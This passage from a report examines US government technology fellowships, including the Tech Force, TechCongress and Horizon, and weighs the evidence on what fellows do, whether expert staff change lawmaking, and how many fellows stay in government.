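The US Digital Corps, a government-run fellowship for early-career technologists, lasted longer. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, employed the fellows and lent them to other agencies. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) describes a July 2026 graduation at which OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the government had "starved for talent". The graduates were probably the 70 fellows who joined in 2024, before the change of administration. LawAI, writing in early 2026, described that cohort as the most recent.

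### The US Tech Force

By December 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again. It launched the US Tech Force to bring in about 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers, to serve for one or two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* described OPM as "reversing course" on its workforce reductions.

OPM runs a central application and assessment for Tech Force, and agencies then interview, hire and pay the recruits. LawAI compared this with the Presidential Management Fellows Program, where the same division of work had left many finalists without jobs. Agencies hire Tech Force members under Schedule A, which lets them skip the ranking of candidates and other steps in ordinary federal hiring, a process that takes about 100 days.

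The new programme still started slowly. OPM had hoped for a pilot group by spring and a full class of 1,000 by September 2026. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work, and by June about 60 had, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM did not lack applicants. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies on 2 June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were ready to hire, though this figure included people from other programmes.

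Officials blamed familiar problems with federal hiring. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said it took too long to bring recruits on board. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security approvals for cloud software, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult for the programme. He was temporarily placed on leave over the post.

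On 17 November 2026 Kupor said that about 500 engineers were at work, half the target for the first class. Kupor thought the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that it would reach its goal. The programme has also added specialised branches. NASA Force began in March, and the Pentagon started War Force in June, according to Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*. In August OPM told agencies to prioritise technology recruits in their hiring plans for the next fiscal year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

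Even a full Tech Force class would replace only part of what agencies lost. Its members mainly build applications, modernise data and introduce AI into government services. LawAI contrasts this work with CAISI's evaluation of advanced models, which was not on the Tech Force's list of projects. Repairing a benefits system, for example, is useful but does not help the government decide whether a new model is safe to release.

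### What technology companies provide

At the launch, OPM named 29 partner companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. It later added nine more, including Cisco and Scale AI. OPM says the companies provide training and events, help former members find private-sector jobs, and nominate their own employees for temporary government service. The administration wants more than 100 managers from these companies to lead the early-career teams.

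Under the IPA, a company could not send these managers. The Tech Force instead makes them federal employees while they take unpaid leave from the company. This raised a problem under section 209, because technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over several years. If the shares kept vesting, the company might appear to be paying for government work. OPM argued that recruits could not realistically give up the shares.

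In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* concluded that such share payments do not in general violate section 209. The department's lawyers looked for "an intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government job and found none in OPM's hypothetical case. The company had awarded the shares before any talks about the Tech Force, and the employee would have received them during any other approved leave.

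The conclusion depends on several favourable assumptions. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their company, which set aside the harder problem under section 208. OPM also described the recruits as young and fairly inexperienced, with no role in making policy, yet its spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the managers would be the main ones to use the ruling. The hypothetical company had many kinds of customer and did not depend on government contracts, which describes Microsoft better than Anduril, a partner that makes weapons for the military.

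Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. An Nvidia manager can easily recuse themselves from a single contract, but staying out of everything that affects Nvidia is harder when their job is to spread AI through an agency. Letting managers keep their shares does bring in experienced people who might otherwise refuse to come.

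### Years to build, weeks to remove

The events of 2025 weaken the case for putting experts in agencies as a long-term investment. A fellowship may take a year to select, train and place someone, who then needs more time to learn how the agency works. A president can close a recruitment programme with one order, and an agency can end an IPA assignment at any time. Replacing people is much slower. In its first 11 months, the Tech Force brought in about 500 people, or about one for every 40 technologists who had left.

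Most of the new recruits are also due to leave within two years. LawAI suggested an executive order that would let them move into permanent posts without competing against the public. In November 2026 a House member introduced a bill with a similar aim (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Either would help the government keep good people longer. But the 2025 departures also included long-serving staff, so a permanent job doesn't guarantee that an expert will still be there when needed.

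The Tech Force could disappear just as quickly. It began with an OPM announcement and a memo, and agencies pay for it from their own budgets. LawAI recommended that Congress give it dedicated funding, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop.

Congress can cut its experts too, as it did in 1995, but members hire their own staff and no single official can dismiss them all. A sponsor such as Horizon can reduce the risk by also placing fellows in congressional offices and think tanks. If an agency post disappears, the fellow may find another host and keep working on the same subject, but the agency still loses their expertise.

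## What fellows do in an office and whether expert staff change lawmaking

Fellows in Congress work more on letters, hearings and meetings than on bills. For the 2018 evaluation *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, David Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. Seven of the ten fellows used letters to advance an issue, six prepared hearings and five took part in meetings with visitors to the office. Three organised or attended round tables, and three wrote internal memos or reports. Only two worked on bills, and one on amendments.

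### Letters, hearings and visitors

A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force, but an agency or company may change its behaviour rather than defend it in public. Shorr found that letters are also fairly easy to learn to write. One fellow said letters shame recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

Crystal Grant, a geneticist who joined Sen. Elizabeth Warren's staff in 2020, preferred oversight to legislation because Democrats were in the minority and a Warren bill had little chance of passing. In an account that TechCongress published, Grant describes working on three bills that were never introduced and finding problems that agencies later fixed. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention corrected its estimate of the risk that people of colour would die of COVID-19. The link between Grant's research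 and the correction rests on Grant's word, and the agency may have had other reasons for the change. But if Grant is right, a count of bills would miss some of the year's most useful work.

Many offices host fellows to help with hearings. Interviewees attributed seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow to the member's committee assignments. During Shorr's research, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the misuse of the platform in the 2016 election. A fellow who had prepared one member for the hearings thought that most of the ten hours of questioning was poor because so few offices had technical staff. The fellow considered their own office an exception, but was not a neutral judge. Comparing the questions that members asked with and without a fellow's help would be a fairer test, but Shorr did not attempt this.

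Fellows and supervisors agreed most about the value of having a fellow in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors. Shorr describes fellows in these meetings as "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". If a company says that a proposed safeguard is technically impossible, an aide who covers ten subjects can only write this down, but someone who has built similar systems can ask which part is impossible and why. Some committee offices told Shorr that such visitors came almost nonstop. The need for this expertise has probably grown since. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer.

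Other work depends on the fellow's skills. One of Shorr's interviewees commissioned many studies from the congressional support agencies. Another phoned offices pursuing technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to drop the proposals. Lars Erik Schönander, who joined the Senate Small Business Committee through TechCongress's January 2024 class, worked partly as a data scientist. Schönander told TechCongress that the Congressional Research Service will analyse data on request but does not specialise in it.

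Schönander used public records to find companies with risky foreign ties in a federal programme that funds research by small businesses. Sen. Joni Ernst called out one of the companies at a hearing, and a later report on the subject got national press coverage. This is better evidence than most that a fellow was useful, because the senator used the findings in public. It also shows that a fellow's work can be very different from what people imagine a technologist advising Congress does.

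### Two months to become useful

Most technologists arrive with little idea of how a congressional office works, but fellows and supervisors told Shorr that newcomers could take on real responsibility within the first month or two. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. When a close colleague left two months into the fellowship, another fellow filled in. A senior committee aide said a fellow was ready to take meetings alone after a couple of months.

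That fellow remembered a less impressive start, saying "In the beginning I probably created more work for them". Colleagues spent longer fixing the fellow's work than they would have spent doing it themselves. Nobody in the office set out to teach the job, so the fellow learned it by watching busy people and taking on some of their tasks. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft for a 2022 fellowship, had a similar experience. She told TechCongress that Congress has no settled plan for bringing in new staff, who learn much of what they need to know by word of mouth.

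Two months is a large part of a short placement, and now leaves TechCongress's early-career fellows at most about six and a half months in their host office. When Shorr asked about longer terms, some interviewees described fellows hitting their stride after a year, by which time an early-career fellow has left. A second term, which Horizon allows, would probably be more useful to the host than the first.

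Much of what fellows have to learn is how to judge what is politically possible. One supervisor said fellows often lack a "political filter". They can see that a change would improve policy, but may not ask whether anyone will notice it or whether voters at home will understand it. Another supervisor advised fellows to help raise the member's profile in the media. Scientists may find this advice dispiriting, but an aide who ignores it will have trouble getting the member's attention for anything else.

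Offices disagreed about how political a fellow's work should be. One office kept fellows away from politically charged subjects, while a supervisor in another thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed. This disagreement mattered less in 2018 than it might have because, according to interviewees, most technology issues other than net neutrality were fairly nonpartisan.

Shorr's evaluation is much better evidence of what fellows do than of how much difference they make. It covered only ten fellows, though these included both members of the first class and five of the six then serving, so Shorr did not simply pick the successes. The study's purpose is a larger weakness. Shorr designed it with TechCongress's founder and told interviewees that it would help the organisation and its funders. It "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness", and Shorr put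 suggested changes to TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report.

The evaluation also has no comparison group. Supervisors praised fellows who had cost them nothing, and Shorr took their satisfaction as evidence that the programme was succeeding. Two supervisors compared TechCongress fellows favourably with those from other programmes, and one of them said that AAAS fellows struggled to get beyond their research specialty. These impressions are useful, but they don't show what the same offices would have done with no fellow, or with an ordinary legislative aide.

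### AI work since 2023

A fellow's contribution to a bill is hard to establish because bills carry the names of members, not staff. The best-documented AI case is Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022. Wagstaff joined the office of Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona in 2023 through a special AAAS group of six AI fellows. The group came together quickly, and Wagstaff interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August.

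In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) described a broad job that included analysing other members' AI bills, meeting companies and constituents, training Kelly's staff to use AI, and working on NASA, commercial space and aviation. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly chose which to pursue. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign explaining what AI can and cannot do, how to protect personal data and how to avoid deception.

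Wagstaff then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, ideally from the Commerce Committee, which would consider it. In an earlier talk, Wagstaff (2025) listed some of the replies. One office objected that Kelly was not on the committee, another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. A fourth might co-sponsor the bill but did not want to lead it. Sen. Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill on 30 July 2024.

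The bill's text confirms its sponsors and contents, while Wagstaff's part in it is known from Wagstaff's own detailed account. A companion bill followed in the House that September. The proposal was reintroduced in the next Congress in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education. It was not among the AI measures that Wagstaff listed for that Congress in February 2026. So 18 months after the bill was first introduced, a very well-qualified fellow in an office that wanted the help had not seen even a modest bill become law. Knowing how language models fail would have helped Wagstaff decide what consumers should learn, but it would have helped much less in finding a Republican to support the bill.

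A committee can keep a project going from one fellow to the next. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes two student fellows at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Liana Keesing, a fellow in 2023, helped organise a hearing that contributed to the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on how the government buys and uses AI. Allison Jia later worked with a team to finalise the text. The committee's chair at the time, Sen. Gary Peters of Michigan, sponsored the bill, which confirms that it was a priority for the host office. This account of the students' work comes from the institution that sent them, but the roles it describes are modest enough to be believable for a summer placement.

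TechCongress says that its fellows helped organise the 2023 Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. It does not name the fellows or quote anyone from the subcommittee. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, is on TechCongress's list of past hosts, but he had a fellow in 2018, so the listing alone does not confirm the claim. Helping to organise the hearing could mean anything from choosing the witnesses and writing the questions to handling logistics.

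A fellow's influence is hardest to judge in a case involving export controls on advanced chips. Sen. Jim Banks of Indiana hosted a Horizon fellow, and while the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

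Horizon told the paper that host offices direct their fellows' work entirely. That could be true whether the fellow drafted the whole bill at Banks's request or had nothing to do with it. The timing alone does not show that the fellow was responsible for the bill.

Lists of fellows' assignments are a little more informative about what offices want. Of TechCongress's 14 fellows in 2025, one worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls for the House select committee on competition with China. Another covered export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which later hired that fellow. Others covered AI for senators of both parties. But these assignments do not show that the fellows changed what their offices did on those subjects.

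### How much staff affect what members produce

Research on permanent staff tests more systematically whether aides affect lawmaking. *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025) uses payroll records from 2016 to 2022 for about 15,000 personal staff of House members, some 2,800 of whom moved between offices. These moves help separate the aide's contribution from the member's. If an aide changes offices, and the new office then writes more bills while the old one writes fewer, the aide is probably part of the reason.

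By this method, staff account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices. The effect appears as soon as an aide arrives and lasts until the aide leaves. Output does not rise before the aide arrives, which makes it less likely that aides are moving to offices that are already becoming busier.

This is strong evidence that members' staff do more than carry out instructions. It is weaker evidence about the laws that result, because the main measure is the number of bills introduced, and most bills die in committee. It also provides little evidence about how fast newcomers become useful, because the people who moved had already worked in another House office and knew the job. They also tended to have longer careers and higher pay than other staff.

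*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) looked more directly at experience. It measured success using the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which tracks each member's bills through five stages, from introduction to becoming law, and gives more weight to important bills. The average member scores 1. The researchers combined these scores with records of House personal staff from 1997 to 2013. Most of their estimates compare the same member across different terms, so lasting differences in talent or ambition between members do not affect those results.

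The table shows how much higher a member's score tended to be with five more years of staff experience.

| Members | Five more years in total across the legislative staff | Five more years for the most experienced legislative aide |
|---|---|---|
| All members | No clear effect | 17% |
| Committee chairs | 14% | 36% |
| Members who are not chairs | No clear effect | 14% |
| First-term members | 11% | No separate estimate |

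One veteran aide seems to matter more than several aides with moderate experience. The 17% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 29%. Committee chairs gain most, probably because they can move a well-prepared bill forward. The average chair scores 4.66, so a 36% increase adds more than one and a half times the average member's score.

The finding about new members is less certain than Crosson and colleagues suggest. They argue that comparing members with themselves rules out one alternative explanation, that members who care most about legislation hire more experienced aides. But a member has only one first term, so the estimate for new members has to compare different people. A new member determined to pass laws may both hire an experienced aide and work harder on legislation. The interval for the 11% estimate also starts barely above zero.

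The other estimates reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A member who becomes more interested in legislation may hire a veteran aide and pass more bills in the same term. The results therefore support keeping experienced aides, but they can't prove how much of the gain the aides caused.

In the study, having a larger legislative staff or spending more on it was not associated with more successful lawmaking. This counts against the idea that a fellow helps mainly by adding another person to share the work, though extra capacity may still help the office run better or answer constituents.

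Seniority also matters in Senate committees. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that committees were more productive when their senior staff had more experience, but less effective when their other staff did. Experience among junior aides probably does not itself make a committee less effective. People may stay longer in junior posts on committees where little is happening, or the result may reflect the general and administrative staff who make up part of the non-senior group. Either way, the finding gives no reason to expect that an experienced person in a junior post will raise a committee's output.

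In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan asked whether offices that had employed the same person became more alike. Using data from 1997 to 2010, they treated two members as linked if the same aide had worked for both in the current Congress or either of the previous two. They tested whether linked members had more similar effectiveness scores than their party status, seniority and committee posts would predict.

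Sharing senior staff, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, made offices only slightly more alike. For each one-point rise in the average score of the linked offices, the member's own predicted score rose by 0.043 points. When the researchers added policy staff, such as legislative assistants, the estimate fell to 0.013 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

They found no effect for lower-level staff, but that group excluded policy staff and consisted of people the researchers did not expect to influence legislation, so the result is less discouraging for fellows than it sounds. The researchers included the group to check whether similar members simply hire similar people. If offices that shared these aides had also been more alike, the result for senior staff would have looked like a product of hiring patterns rather than staff influence.

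In a second check, the researchers tested whether offices were already alike before they shared a senior aide, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a similarity as large as the main finding. A fellow's work is most like that of the policy staff, for whom the evidence on effectiveness is inconclusive.

Policy staff did seem to affect how members vote. When Montgomery and Nyhan included them in the analysis, linked members had slightly more similar voting records, though senior staff alone made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that policy aides advise on hundreds of votes that senior staff have no time to study. Kao and Ji found that members account for most of the differences in the bills their offices write on the main left–right scale, but that staff account for about 80% on less partisan issues. A fellow who advises on an obscure technical question may therefore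 influence the member's position more than the number of bills the member passes.

### An expert who is new to Congress

None of this research measures fellows directly. Kao and Ji use payroll records, which leave out people the House does not pay, so their method would credit a fellow's work to the member or to colleagues. The other studies of experience count years in Congress rather than knowledge of a subject, so Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA, would have started with no experience by their measure.

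An understanding of machine learning is general expertise, which many employers value. Knowing which committee aide to call, or when an amendment has a chance, is institution-specific expertise, which is worth much more in Congress than elsewhere. Research suggests that institution-specific expertise helps members pass laws, but there is little research on whether general expertise does.

One of Shorr's interviewees, among the most experienced in policy, thought technical knowledge mattered less than thinking strategically and breaking a problem into pieces small enough to act on. The fellow attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist". In the fellow's view, an engineer knows far more than an office can use, and that knowledge is worth little without a sense of what is practical.

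The argument fits the research on experience, but it has limits. The same fellow admitted that there are too few technologists with a background in advocacy to fill a programme. Skill in advocacy also doesn't help a fellow find technical errors, and an effective activist who is wrong about the technology could do more harm than an awkward engineer who is right. Another fellow described an issue squarely within their own field on which they disagreed with one current and one former fellow. The experience made this fellow more cautious about subjects outside that field.

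Effectiveness scores would not detect this kind of harm. A bill that becomes law gets the same credit whether its definition of an AI system is sound or so broad that it covers ordinary spreadsheets, so a fellow who corrects the definition improves the law without raising the score. The score may fall if a fellow persuades a member to abandon a bad bill. The scores also leave out letters, hearings and private meetings, where Shorr's fellows did most of their work. The research therefore gives little reason to expect that a fellow will help a member pass more laws, but it does not show whether a fellow makes those laws better.

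A newcomer's inexperience matters less if someone else in the office can make up for it. Crosson and colleagues' results suggest that a fellow should work closely with a veteran aide who can judge whether an idea has a chance and guide it through the process, so that the fellow can concentrate on whether the idea would work. Shorr similarly recommended that each fellowship class include one or two people with policy backgrounds who could guide the others.

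The research also supports placing fellows with people who have power over the agenda. The same technical advice can go further with a committee chair than with a first-term member in the minority. According to Kao and Ji, committee staff take over much of the work once a bill reaches the committee, so a fellow there can still correct a text that a personal office can no longer control. Most of TechCongress's 2026 fellows went to personal offices, perhaps because they cared about a particular member's work or because those offices needed the help more. But if the aim is to improve the laws that pass, a committee is probably the better place for a fellow who can get a place there.

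Fellows can gain institution-specific expertise, but a year gives them little time to do so. Crosson and colleagues found that the longest-serving legislative aide in an average House office in 2013–14 had seven years of experience in Congress, and that the largest gains came from adding several more years. A fellow who leaves after 12 months has learned enough to be useful, but the office loses that knowledge. A fellow the office hires could eventually become a veteran aide who also understands the technology.

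## Whether fellows stay in government

By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress' 130 fellows (27%) had gotten permanent jobs in Congress, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni move into full-time roles in policy and government, but that category is much wider than permanent jobs in Congress. Neither figure shows how long people stay, or how many would have worked in government without a fellowship.

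### What the programmes count

TechCongress counts a conversion only when Congress hires the fellow, so someone who goes on to the Commerce Department or a think tank does not count. In June 2025, TechCongress reported 30 conversions among 123 fellows. It said the rest had gone on to careers in the public and private sectors but did not say how many went to each. Fourteen of the 123 were still in their fellowships. Among the 109 who had finished, the conversion rate was 28%.

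Five of those 14 then found permanent jobs, a better result than average, though two fewer hires would have put the class below average. Connor Sandagata became a policy adviser to Sen. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Ilona Bodnar joined the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee to work on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. The House Foreign Affairs Committee hired Rahul Hebbar to work on export controls and technical standards. The other two became legislative assistants to House members, and technology is only part of their job. One of them, Dhruv Kathuria, also handles labour, trade and consumer protection for Rep. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois. A fellow who stays therefore adds a technologist to the staff, but may spend much of the week on other subjects.

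Horizon's figure of more than 90%, which comes from the 2027 call that Binghamton University reposted, does not separate government from other policy work. Horizon places some fellows in think tanks, so a fellow who then takes a permanent think-tank job presumably counts as a success without ever having worked for the government. The previous year's advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, reports the same share, along with a second figure of 100% that also includes alumni who went to graduate school.

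Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, evaluated Horizon when it had placed just over 50 fellows. All the fellows it interviewed planned to continue in public service, and everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge considered Horizon one of the best bets in its field, but thought it "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers. It is still too early to judge the long-term effect, because Horizon's first class started only in 2022.

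The government-run US Digital Corps uses a definition between the two. Its director reported that 87% of the 71 fellows who graduated in the summer of 2026 were continuing in full-time government jobs (Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*). That rate is surprisingly high, given that the government had recently pushed out thousands of technologists. But these fellows were already federal employees and had spent two years in agencies that needed people to build software. To stay, a TechCongress fellow has to find an office that can pay a salary, usually after less than a year.

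| Programme | Share who stay | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 27% (35 of 130) | A permanent job on the staff of Congress |
| Horizon | Over 90% | A full-time role in policy or government, apparently including think tanks |
| US Digital Corps, class of 2026 | 87% (of 71) | A full-time job anywhere in government |

These rates can't be used to rank the programmes because each programme counts different jobs. TechCongress's rate would be higher than 27% if it counted every alumnus who worked on policy anywhere, and Horizon's would be far below 90% if it counted only jobs in Congress. The most useful figure for Horizon would be the share of alumni on a government payroll one year and five years after their placement ends, with Congress and the agencies shown separately.

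### Fellows compared with finalists

A high retention rate may mean that a fellowship draws people into government, or that it picks people who were going there anyway. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing fellows with finalists, who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. Like the fellows, the finalists wanted a government fellowship enough to apply, and they came close to getting one.

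The study covers 2,141 people in 17 cohorts from four programmes. Foster America works on child welfare, Govern For America places people in state governments, and the Public Rights Project supplies lawyers to state and local offices. The fourth is the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which President Trump closed in 2025. None of the four specialises in AI. The researchers took job histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles, and followed each person for up to 19 years, from about ten years before they applied to nine years after.

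They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the share working in government changed in each group, rather than just the shares after the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share rose from 20% before the programme to 70% afterwards among fellows, and from 25% to 45% among finalists. The finalists' rise of 20 percentage points is an estimate of how much the fellows' share would have risen without the fellowship. Subtracting it from the fellows' rise of 50 points gives an estimated effect of 30 points.

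After this adjustment, the estimated gap was also 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship ended, with fellows more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but was still detectable eight years after the fellowship began. It arose because finalists had found other jobs, not because they were out of work or had gone back to university. Compared with fellows, finalists were 12 points more likely to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to be in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to be elsewhere in the private sector.

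Many finalists also entered government without a fellowship. About 57% worked there at some point in the years after the fellowship period, which suggests that a programme can't take credit for every alumnus who enters public service. The 33-point gap between this figure and Horizon's 90% doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, though, because the 57% covers several years and Horizon's figure covers a different set of jobs.

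The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the fellowship. That is doubtful if selectors choose the applicants who seem most committed to a public career, as good selectors would. Finalists in the Presidential Management Fellows Program became fellows only if an agency hired them, and some of those who did not become fellows had presumably taken a better offer elsewhere. Either problem would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

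The result also applies to some fellowships better than others. Presidential Management Fellows were already federal employees, and their agencies could keep them in much the same jobs when the two years ended. TechCongress fellows aren't on a government payroll, so they can stay only if there is a vacant, funded position. The study also counts any job in federal, state or local government as staying, which includes a fellow who leaves for a city housing department but not one who joins a think tank to work on AI policy.

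The effect could be larger or smaller than 30 points for AI specialists. Most could earn much more at a technology company, so fewer of them would probably join the government without a fellowship, which leaves more people a fellowship could bring in. The higher pay also gives fellows a stronger reason to leave afterwards. Nobody has compared TechCongress's or Horizon's fellows with the finalists who were not selected, although both organisations know who those finalists were and could use public profiles to find out where most of them went.

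Linos and colleagues say that their study can't identify why fellows stay. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos suggested that they stay because fellowships replace dozens of confusing job applications with one, provide a group of peers, and carry prestige. TechCongress and Horizon share these features, which is some reason to expect a similar effect, but the study did not test any of these explanations.

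### How many years a fellowship adds

A 30-point gap means that about three in ten fellows work in government the year after the fellowship but would not have done so without it. The total years of service this adds depend on how quickly the gap closes. If, purely for illustration, it falls evenly from 30 points to 10 over eight years, the average gap is 20 points. Each fellow then adds an average of 0.2 years of government service per year, or 1.6 years over the whole period.

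This total is slightly too high, because the study's eight years start with the fellowship itself. That leaves seven years after a one-year fellowship, for a total of 1.4 years, and six after a two-year fellowship, for a total of 1.2. The assumed decline in the gap affects the total more. For a one-year fellowship, the total would be about one year if the gap dropped to 10 points by the third year and stayed there, and 1.75 years if it fell only to 20. Any effect after the eighth year would add to these totals.

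At 1.4 years each, a TechCongress class of 15 would add 21 years of government service after the fellowship, equivalent to three extra people working in government throughout the seven years. Horizon's 2026 class of 35 would add the equivalent of seven. These numbers are small for a government with more than two million civilian employees, but large compared with the fewer than twenty technologists Moore believed Congress employed in 2021.

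Fellows also vary widely around this average. Most of the added service probably comes from a minority who would otherwise have gone to a university or a company but instead spend many years in government. The other fellows would have entered government anyway, or leave as soon as the placement ends. A sponsor can increase the total added service by finding more people like those in the minority, who may not be the applicants who seem most certain to have a public career.

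Some alumni will work on subjects other than AI policy or in posts with little influence, and the value of their later years of service depends partly on when very capable AI arrives. The estimate also assumes that agencies can still keep people. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies that year to lay off nearly all employees on probation, including recent Presidential Management Fellows, whose probation lasted two years. The eight-year result can include only people who started their fellowships by about 2017, and they spent most of their careers under more stable conditions.

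### Why Congress loses people who want to stay

Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third are able to. That means about half of those who want to stay do. Fellows can say they would like to stay without committing to anything, and some who wanted to stay may have turned down a job because of the salary. Even so, the gap suggests that Congress could keep considerably more fellows if it offered more positions and better pay.

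How much a fellow would lose in pay by staying depends on the programme and the job. The median House legislative assistant earned $78,605 in 2024, in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). That is about what TechCongress pays its early-career fellows, but 22% less than it pays senior ones. A Horizon fellow on the standard $130,000 would take a 40% cut. House committees pay their policy specialists, usually called professional staff members, a median of $120,873, which is only 7% below Horizon's rate. A committee job is therefore more realistic for an experienced fellow who wants to stay.

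House members also have little room to create jobs. Their office budgets rose in 2023 but have been flat since, and staff numbers began to fall again in 2025, according to *When Interns Become Infrastructure* by Awan, a former official in the House's administrative office. Awan used payroll records to show that members are replacing permanent junior staff with temporary workers. The number of staff assistants and legislative correspondents, the usual entry-level posts, fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Interns and other temporary workers now make up about 19% of members' office staff, nearly as large a share as legislative staff.

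The decline shows how offices behave when money is short and temporary help is cheap, though it doesn't directly explain why so few fellows convert, because fellows compete for more senior jobs than these. An office that can get another free fellow next January has less reason to spend part of a flat budget on keeping its current one. Under TechCongress's theory of change, a good fellow persuades the office to create a permanent post. The conversion rate suggests that this happens in a minority of cases, though it wouldn't count an office that let its fellow go and later hired a different technologist.

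Pay matters especially for technologists because other employers also value their expertise. In *Expertise acquisition in Congress*, Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2024) borrow the distinction between general and institution-specific expertise from labour economics and argue that each creates a different problem for Congress. People will acquire general expertise at their own expense because it helps them get a better job, but Congress must then match other employers' offers to keep them. People with institution-specific expertise tend to stay because no one else will pay much for it, but for the same reason few will put in the effort to acquire it unless their office bears some of the cost.

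Fong and colleagues tested this on one skill, overseeing the executive branch. They combined congressional payrolls with records of free training that three nonprofits offered between 2011 and 2021, from one-hour seminars to two-day courses. Comparing each member's office with itself over time, they found that it sent 0.015 fewer aides to each session during the member's last term, a large drop given that the average office sent only 0.025. If the skill were general, attendance should have risen in that term, because the aides would soon need new jobs.

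Aides who showed an interest in the training were also about 30% less likely to leave Congress at any given time than those who did not. There was no detectable difference between aides who attended the sessions and those who only applied or expressed interest, so the training itself may not have kept anyone there. The overall pattern is still consistent with the training teaching a skill that is worth more inside Congress than outside it.

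Knowledge of AI is probably easier to take to other employers. Fong and colleagues did not study it, but they suggest that expertise in a policy subject "might be general", in which case Congress would struggle to keep its best people against outside competition. It is reasonable to infer that this applies strongly to machine learning, which companies, universities and investors all pay for. A fellowship brings Congress someone who already knows the subject, but the outside money that made this possible ends with the fellowship.

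A year in Congress teaches fellows how the institution works, which should make them more valuable to the host office and so more likely to stay. It may also make them more attractive to a company's Washington office, which needs people who understand both AI and how a bill moves through committee. A New America report based on surveys in 2017 and 2019, summarised by LegBranch, found that 40% to 45% of congressional staff expected their next job to be in the private sector, and that about half of those wanted to become lobbyists. TechCongress does not say how many of its alumni have moved to the private sector or become lobbyists.

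Fong and colleagues count influence over policy, access to a member of Congress and interesting work, along with salary, among the rewards that keep people in a job. Congress can offer technologists a good deal of the first three, and many fellows have already accepted a lower salary to work there. Specialists who want to write AI law can do so in very few other places. However, fellows can stay only if such jobs exist, and the jobs may not last.

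Someone who works for a single member of Congress can lose the job at the next election. Fong and colleagues found that in a typical office whose member won re-election, 68% of the staff were still in Congress at the end of the following year. The figure was 39% where the member retired and 30% where the member lost. A fellow who takes a staff job in a member's personal office faces this risk, and may leave Congress with the knowledge gained there for reasons unrelated to pay or performance.

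### Whether fellows leave before knowledge builds up

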